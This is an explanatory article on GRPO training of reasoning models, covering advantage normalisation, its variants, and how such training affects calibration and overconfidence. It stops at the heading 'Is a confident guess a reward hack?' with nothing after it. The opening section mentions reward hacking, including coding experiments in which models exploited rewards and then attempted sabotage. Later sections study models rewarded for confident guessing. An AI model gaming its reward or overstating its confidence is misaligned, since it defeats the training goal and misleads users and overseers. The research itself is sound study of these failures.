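# Reward hacking and overconfidence in GRPO-style training of reasoning models

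## How GRPO trains a reasoning model

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. Developers use it mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it a year later to train DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before answering.

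A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete response, including reasoning and answer, that the policy produces during training. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which the system collects rollouts, computes a reward for each and updates the policy, which then produces the next rollouts. An error in the rewards can therefore affect what the model samples later.

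An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts RLVR as the newest of three methods for refining a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The older two are imitating example answers and tuning to human preferences. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model had to give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but no part of the score depended on whether the reasoning was sound or how much probability the model had assigned to its answer.

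DeepSeek preferred rules to a learned judge because of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Preference tuning normally relies on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how people would rate a response. The policy can drift towards responses that this network rates highly but people rate poorly. DeepSeek had found that reward models were open to hacking in large-scale training, so it didn't use them for reasoning tasks. A program that checks answers by rule is harder to exploit, but it can still be hacked. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in production coding environments where models learned to exploit the reward and then misbehaved more broadly, even attempting sabotage. Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026), based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that rose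 for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### One step, with numbers

A GRPO step starts from a prompt $q$. The policy samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes each rollout's *advantage*, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

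The numerator is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward. The denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. Dividing by it is called *standard-deviation normalisation*.

Suppose the policy samples 8 rollouts and 2 are right. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With $k$ right answers in a group of $G$ rollouts, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*), which here is $\sqrt{12}/8 = 0.433$. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so the group's advantages sum to zero.

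The advantages depend only on how the answers in a group compare with each other. Some systems give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't penalize it more heavily. With 2 right answers out of 8, the mean reward is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so the advantages are still +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero, and the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, whether the eight answers were all right or all wrong. Such unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, that is about 66% at $G = 8$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve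 rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. They also proved that the size of the update from a mixed group, before any clipping, is proportional to the spread. The spread is largest, at 0.5, when four answers are right and four are wrong.

### From advantage to update

The advantages feed into an objective, a quantity that the trainer increases by adjusting the model's parameters. In *DeepSeekMath* it has this form:

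$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\Big], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

$$C_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts and the groups sampled for them.
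- $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token.
- $J_i$ is rollout $i$'s contribution, an average over all its tokens, and $C_{i,t}$ is the clipped gain from one token.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as it now stands, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollouts.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the two probabilities for one token: 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely since sampling.
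- $\varepsilon$ sets how far that ratio can move before the objective stops rewarding the move.
- $D_{i,t}$ measures distance from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs.

The advantage $A_i$ has no token index $t$, so every token in a response gets the same value. In the example, each token of a right response gets +1.73, even in a muddled step that happened not to make the answer wrong, and each token of a wrong response gets −0.58, even in the sound steps before the mistake.

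GRPO took the clip from the older Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it because maximising the unclipped objective would lead to excessively large updates. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a right rollout gets no further push upwards once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a wrong rollout gets no further push downwards once its ratio falls below 0.8. The clip has an effect only when the trainer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, because on the first update the policy being trained is identical to the one that generated the rollouts and every ratio is 1. The *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 parts and updated on each in turn. In the first reinforcement learning stage, it set $\varepsilon$ to 10,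 which is so wide a range that the clip rarely takes effect.

The last term keeps the policy close to a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. For each token, $D_{i,t} = x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the two probabilities are equal, $x$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, $x$ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19, before multiplication by $\beta$. DeepSeek used $\beta = 0.04$ in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, where it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

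Many later systems leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty mattered for learned reward models because they are accurate only on text similar to their training data, and that a rule-based checker doesn't have this weakness. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed for the reference model.

### PPO and RLOO

All three algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for the prompt, from the reward. This keeps an easy problem from producing large updates just because most answers to it are right. The algorithms differ in how they estimate the baseline.

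PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) counts up to four models in memory at once during PPO training. The value model is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token and the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the group's mean reward. This seems to do little harm, since *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm that knows the true value function.

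REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models in the same month as *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts from each rollout's reward the mean reward of the *other* rollouts. In the example, the baseline for a right rollout is 1/7, because one of the seven others is right, and the baseline for a wrong rollout is 2/7. Bay and Yearick show that the result differs from subtracting the whole group's mean only by a constant factor, $G/(G-1)$, which a change in the learning rate can absorb. GRPO differs from RLOO because it also divides by the spread. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identifies this division as a cause of overconfident predictions.

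| Method | Baseline | Division by spread | Right rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | mean of all 8 (0.25) | yes | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO without the division | mean of all 8 (0.25) | no | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | mean of the other 7 (0.14 or 0.29) | no | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| PPO, if the value model predicts 0.25 throughout | value estimate (0.25) | no | +0.75 | −0.25 |

### From DeepSeekMath to the variants of 2026

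DeepSeek's first GRPO run, small by later standards, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been tuned on worked solutions. With 64 rollouts per question, the run raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewards came from a learned reward model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, the company switched to rule-based rewards and started from a model with no tuning on example answers. Over 10,400 steps with 16 rollouts per question, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

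Other researchers had trouble reproducing this. Using plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University scored only 30 points on the same competition, against 47 for DeepSeek's own run on that model. In *DAPO* (2025), they reached 50 by raising the upper limit of the clip from 0.2 to 0.28, sampling until each batch contained only mixed groups, weighting every token in the batch equally, and softening the treatment of responses that exceeded the length limit. They also dropped the KL penalty. Filtering out unanimous groups was the last change and produced the largest gain, 8 points, though the order of the changes may have affected how much each one added. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the spread and the division by response length.

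Both variants are in use in 2026 alongside the original. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) compares its own method with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that computes the probability ratio once per response instead of once per token. Verma's handbook has a chapter on Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as alternatives to GRPO. A training run labeled "GRPO" therefore may or may not include the division by the spread, the KL penalty or the unanimous groups.

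### Exploration, and a puzzle

GRPO can learn only from responses that the policy generates. *Exploration* is the sampling of varied responses, including unlikely ones, to find better ones. Liu and colleagues point out that if a model never samples a response with the right final answer, reinforcement learning cannot improve it, because there is no reward to learn from. They tested several base models before training, and all of them could get at least one right answer in eight tries.

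Training tends to reduce that variety. In their first runs with plain GRPO, the DAPO researchers saw the policy's randomness fall quickly, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical. They attributed this partly to the clip. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive stops, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08 and so no effective limit. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a related pattern, in which reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy by majority vote over many samples but not its chance of producing at least one right answer among them. Training seemed to make right answers the model could already produce more frequent, without adding new ones.

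A model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers becomes more confident in them, which is fine if those answers are right. But *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model was trained with plain GRPO on mathematics problems, its confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness as training went on.

It is odd that GRPO could make a model more confident in a wrong answer, because a wrong answer never earns a positive advantage as long as the checker is accurate. In a mixed group of $G$ rollouts with $k$ right answers, a wrong rollout's advantage is $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, which is negative for every possible $k$. In a group where every answer is wrong, the advantage is exactly zero.

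## What confidence means, and whether this training inflates it

Several research groups have reported that GRPO makes models overconfident, but they haven't all measured the same thing. Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to its own tokens, the number it writes when asked how sure it is, or the share of repeated samples that agree. Training can raise one of these while another stays the same or falls.

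### Three measurements called confidence

*Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it generates text. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability of the whole response, the product of all its token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the final answer's tokens only. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is right. A correct solution that could be worded in many ways has a low probability as a whole response. The final answer's tokens have a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound, because, as Damani and colleagues point out, the model has usually committed to an answer during its reasoning.

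*Stated confidence*, which most papers call verbalised confidence, is a number that the model writes after its answer. Ma and colleagues prompt the model for a number between 0 and 1 and give 0.83 as an example. The model samples this number like any other text, and it tends to reuse the same few values. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that one GRPO-trained model used only 21 different values across seven sets of mathematics problems.

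*Agreement* is the share of repeated samples that reach the same final answer. Measuring it requires no access to the model's probabilities and no extra question in the prompt, but ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one.

The same wrong answer can have a confidence of 0.99, 0.9 or 0.4, depending on how confidence is measured. Suppose a model is asked ten times how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 46. The model gets 46 in six responses, but in the other four it doesn't subtract the overlap and gets 52. In one of those four, the working ends with "33 + 19 =", and the model gives the token "52" a probability of 0.99. It then states a confidence of 0.9. But 52 appears in only 4 of the 10 responses, which gives a confidence of 0.4 when measured by agreement.

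### Scoring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual test sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

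$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 20 questions and states one of three confidence values each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
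|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 too high |
| 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 too low |

The ECE is (10/20 × 0.35) + (5/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0.10) = 0.225. ECE counts both underconfidence and overconfidence, so Ma and colleagues also report *positive calibration error* (PCE), which adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the example, PCE leaves out the last row and is 0.20.

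The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness. The example has 11 right and 9 wrong answers, which make 99 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 39 pairs, and 36 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (39 + 18)/99 = 0.58.

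A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. A model that gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8 has a perfect AUROC, but if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is 0.45.

Overconfidence is also different from error. In the table, the model gets three of its five 0.30 answers wrong, but it is underconfident on them because 40% are right. A model that states 0.99 on simple sums and gets 99 out of 100 right is calibrated, so its high confidence does no harm. A *hallucination* is a made-up claim that the model presents as fact. Benchmarks often count hallucinations without measuring the model's confidence, so you can infer little about calibration from a hallucination rate. A model that invents a date and gives it a 20% chance has hallucinated,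 but it isn't overconfident if one in five such guesses turns out right.

### Ma and colleagues' measurements

Models can be overconfident before GRPO training, so the question is whether GRPO makes them more so. Ma and colleagues tested several existing models on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Every model had an ECE above 0.3, mostly because its confidence was too high.

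To find out, they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps with groups of eight rollouts. They report that its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and its PCE on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The paper's description of this result doesn't name the kind of confidence, but its main results table shows that the PCE figures are for token-probability confidence. In the table, PCE rises from 0.312 to 0.362 when averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and from 0.431 to 0.505 on the 2024 AIME alone. The text seems to have mislabeled the five-benchmark averages as AIME results, though PCE rises in both cases.

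The same table shows the opposite change for stated confidence. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363 and its ECE from 0.435 to 0.372. So by Ma and colleagues' measure, GRPO made Qwen3-8B more overconfident in its token probabilities but less overconfident in the confidence it stated. AUROC fell for both, from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. This weaker link between confidence and correctness resembles what Dai and colleagues saw in plain GRPO and call calibration collapse.

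The token-probability figures also have some internal problems. PCE leaves out some of the terms that make up ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, but the table gives an average PCE of 0.362 and an average ECE of 0.248 after training. Perhaps the researchers divided PCE by only the number of answers in the overconfident bins, which could make it larger. It is also unclear which problems the average confidences of 0.88 and 0.98 come from. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the trained model had an average confidence of 0.98 on the 2024 AIME, where it got 42.5% right, its ECE would be at least 0.555, but the table gives 0.370. The averages may come from the training problems instead. They are also unlikely to be plain products of token probabilities, because a 1,000-token response reaches 0.88 only if its tokens have a typical probability of 0.9999.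 The rise in token-probability confidence is believable, especially since the policy's randomness tends to fall during GRPO training, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

### How ECE can fall as a model grows surer

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose its stated confidence is 0.95 on every answer and training raises its accuracy from 40% to 60%. Its ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.35, although its stated confidence hasn't changed. Even if training raised its stated confidence to 1.00, ECE would still fall to 0.40. Ma and colleagues introduced PCE because of this problem, but PCE doesn't solve it, because PCE and ECE are equal for a model that is overconfident in every bin.

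An experiment by Damani and colleagues shows the effect clearly. They compared ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, with their proposed reward, which also scores confidence. For the ordinary run, they used a version of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had reason to doubt its answer. They asked the model to state its confidence only at the test, not during this training.

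On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 after training, but the model also became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. When a model is consistently overconfident, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. That sum rose from about 0.93 to 1.00, which means the trained model's confidence was almost total on every question. Its AUROC was 0.50, as it would be if it gave every answer the same confidence. ECE fell only because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

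The researchers also tested the model on six datasets that it hadn't trained on, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, so it couldn't offset the rise in confidence, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, followed the same pattern. ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics but rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on five other datasets. These are the clearest measurements of inflation because they show stated confidence rising where the model had learned almost nothing new.

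After training, the model's token probabilities still distinguished correct from incorrect answers to some extent, while its stated confidence no longer did. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence, though its ECE of 0.36 was almost the same. When Damani and colleagues asked the same model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence number, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39 on the six other datasets, but only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA.

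### A GRPO run without inflation

Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with plain GRPO, as a baseline for their own calibration method, and got quite different results. Averaged over three runs of training on mathematics, accuracy on mathematics rose from 43.9% to 70.6%, ECE for stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199, and AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.775. The model became more accurate without becoming more confident, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better.

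The table compares the three papers' stated-confidence results. One column adds accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin, and is otherwise an upper limit on it.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA, after training on it | 0.397 → 0.630 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
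| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | 0.533 → 0.539 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 0.464 → 0.574 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.439 → 0.706 | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.644 → 0.775 |
| Fan and colleagues, code, after training on code | 0.455 → 0.581 | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.690 → 0.753 |
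| Fan and colleagues, code, after training on mathematics | 0.455 → 0.495 | 0.418 → 0.315 | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.690 → 0.721 |

The last row most closely matches Damani and colleagues' test on unfamiliar tasks, and it goes against their result. Accuracy on code rose by only four points after training on mathematics, while ECE fell by ten.

The disagreement between Ma's group and Fan's is harder to explain because both trained the same model on problems from the same collection. Before training, both measured an AUROC of 0.674 for the model's stated confidence on the 2024 AIME. After training, Ma's group measured 0.556 and Fan's group measured 0.820, though Fan's results varied widely between runs.

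The prompt may be part of the explanation. Fan and colleagues made the model list specific steps that could be wrong before it stated its confidence, while Ma and colleagues asked for the number straight after the answer. A test by Damani and colleagues with an added analysis suggests that this helps, but only modestly. The untrained model in Fan's comparison had the same instructions and was still badly overconfident, so the prompt can't explain everything. Fan and colleagues also trained their model differently, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per response, against 3,000 in Ma's runs, and using twice the learning rate. Their model's accuracy also rose far more, reaching 61% on the 2024 AIME, while Ma's reached about 40%. No experiment in either paper separates the effects of these factors.

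Even in Fan and colleagues' run, the trained model remained overconfident on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME it was right 45% of the time and had an ECE of 0.396. GRPO hadn't made the model more confident, but it hadn't trained it to report lower confidence in its wrong answers either. The model's probabilities contained some information about which answers were wrong that its reported confidence missed. When the researchers averaged over the digits the model might have written, instead of using the one number it sampled, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864. ECE hardly moved, from 0.199 to 0.192.

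### What happens to agreement

Agreement should rise if training concentrates the policy on fewer answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for a high average reward can leave much of a policy's probability on single outputs. Ma and colleagues go further and claim that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness. They argue that, without a term that rewards variety, the best possible policy gives one correct response a probability of 1.

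The proof by Ma and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion, that any policy producing only correct responses is optimal, however it spreads its probability among them. A policy that puts all its probability on one correct response earns no more than one that varies its wording or even its method. A policy that was always right would also be justified in its certainty, so the argument for overconfidence depends on new problems. Ma and colleagues argue that a policy with nearly all its probability on one response to a training problem will behave similarly on slightly different problems, where that response may be wrong. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish how often it happens.

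If it does happen, agreement stops being a useful warning, because it is 100% when all eight samples give the same wrong answer. Stated confidence can be too high even when samples still disagree. Damani and colleagues added up the confidence their models stated in each different answer to the same question. Since only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the total often exceeded 1 for the model trained with ordinary RLVR, which means the model was highly confident in contradictory answers.

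### From small models to frontier models

Most of these figures come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues repeated their mathematics comparison on two smaller versions of Qwen3, with one training run at each size. After GRPO, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.391 and an accuracy of 46%, compared with 0.221 and 66% for the 4-billion model and 0.174 and 72% for the 8-billion model. Higher accuracy accounts for most of the improvement in ECE with size. During training, the sum of accuracy and ECE rose from 0.80 to 0.85 in the smallest model and fell slightly in the other two, so only the smallest may have become more confident.

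Ma and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and one from another family, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. ECE fell on all five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen. For Llama it fell on four but rose on the 2024 AIME, from 0.710 to 0.731, even though accuracy went up from 3.3% to 5.0%. Size is clearly not the only factor, since results differ this much between models of the same size and even between two runs on the same model.

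Evidence is scarcer for the largest models. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the view that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration, but GPT-4's training relied on human preferences rather than checked answers. Published figures for recent models mostly measure hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI counted how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

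These are real gains in factual accuracy, but neither of OpenAI's two measures uses the model's confidence. A model could make a third as many errors and still be completely certain of each wrong answer. Knowledge and caution can also diverge widely. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted that it didn't know. This measure is closer to overconfidence than a plain error rate is, but it still measures the decision to answer rather than a stated probability.

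The results from small models are therefore good evidence that GRPO can inflate confidence, but weak evidence of how much it does so in a frontier model. Frontier models go through several kinds of training, and a score for the finished model doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. They also get so many standard benchmark problems right that their ECE would be low even if they were certain of every answer. A useful test would compare a model's stated confidence just before and just after reinforcement learning, on questions where its accuracy had barely changed, as Damani and colleagues did with their six other datasets.

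## Why guessing pays, and rewards that put a price on confidence

The usual explanation for overconfident language models is that their training rewards guessing. When a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a guess might earn the point and "I don't know" never does. This correctly explains why a trained model would answer questions it has little chance of getting right, but not why it would then claim to be 95% sure, because the reward is the same whatever confidence it states.

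### The guessing argument

The argument has four premises:

- A right answer earns 1.
- A wrong answer earns 0.
- Declining to answer also earns 0, because the checker finds no right answer in the response.
- The model can produce at least one answer that has some chance of being right.

If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is better even when $p$ is 0.01. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this holds for any scoring of this kind, whatever the model believes about the answer. If the fourth premise fails and no available answer could be right, guessing and declining both earn 0.

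Kalai and colleagues wrote about benchmarks rather than training rewards. Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, so a benchmark that gives no credit for declining to answer favours models that guess. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors.

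The errors start earlier, in the initial training on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model has no reliable way to learn arbitrary facts that rarely appear in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward declining.

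The argument carries over to RLVR because the reward is the same right-or-wrong score. In GRPO, the effect of that reward depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose that of eight rollouts, two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes declining less likely on any problem the model sometimes solves. On a problem it never solves, all eight rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. GRPO therefore discourages declining on hopeless problems only indirectly, through a habit of answering that spreads from problems where guesses are sometimes right.

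### Charging for wrong answers

Some exams discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tie the size of the deduction to a threshold $t$, the chance of being right above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

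which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model scores higher by declining. Without the penalty, the same guess averages +0.3. With the penalty, an answer with a 75% chance of being right breaks even, and one with a 90% chance averages +0.6.

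In GRPO, this penalty can encourage declining only if the model sometimes declines. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, standard-deviation normalisation cancels the penalty, just as it cancels the difference between scoring wrong answers 0 and −1. One refusal in the group changes the result:

| Response | Rollouts | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
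| Right | 2 | +1.73 | +1.46 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | −0.58 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.58 | −0.76 |

With the penalty, training makes the refusal more likely instead of less. A model that never declines produces no refusals for training to reinforce, so developers may have to teach it to decline before the penalty can help.

The right threshold depends on the stakes, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method for reducing hallucination in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. When the prompt didn't mention scoring and the researchers counted only right answers, the method lowered every model's score, and GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to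 0.42. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and the researchers applied it, the method raised every score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30.

The test also gives evidence of overconfidence that doesn't depend on stated probabilities. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking method, which is worse than if they had declined every question. These finished models had gone through many kinds of training, so we can't tell from this result how much of the overconfidence came from reinforcement learning.

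### Stated confidence earns nothing

The guessing argument is about whether to answer, which is separate from how sure the model claims to be. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model writes a confidence after it. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the model earns 0.3 on average whether it writes 0.3 or 0.99. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a miscalibration penalty as the average reward a model loses by stating a confidence other than the true probability. For a right-or-wrong reward, this penalty is always zero, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages overconfidence.

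GRPO's updates have the same property on average. Once the model has written an answer, any confidence it states gets the same advantage, so over many samples the updates towards different confidence levels cancel out. Stated confidence can still change during training, because updates to the reasoning and the answer alter parameters that also produce the confidence number, and because a limited number of samples leaves some random drift. The guessing argument doesn't predict the direction of these side effects.

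Unlike Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues had their model state a confidence in every response during ordinary RLVR training, but the reward depended only on the answer and the format. On problems from Big-Math, this model ended up more overconfident than models whose reward also scored confidence. This could be because the model was overconfident before training and nothing corrected it. That wouldn't explain an actual rise in confidence, like the one Damani and colleagues measured.

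### Is a confident guess a reward hack?

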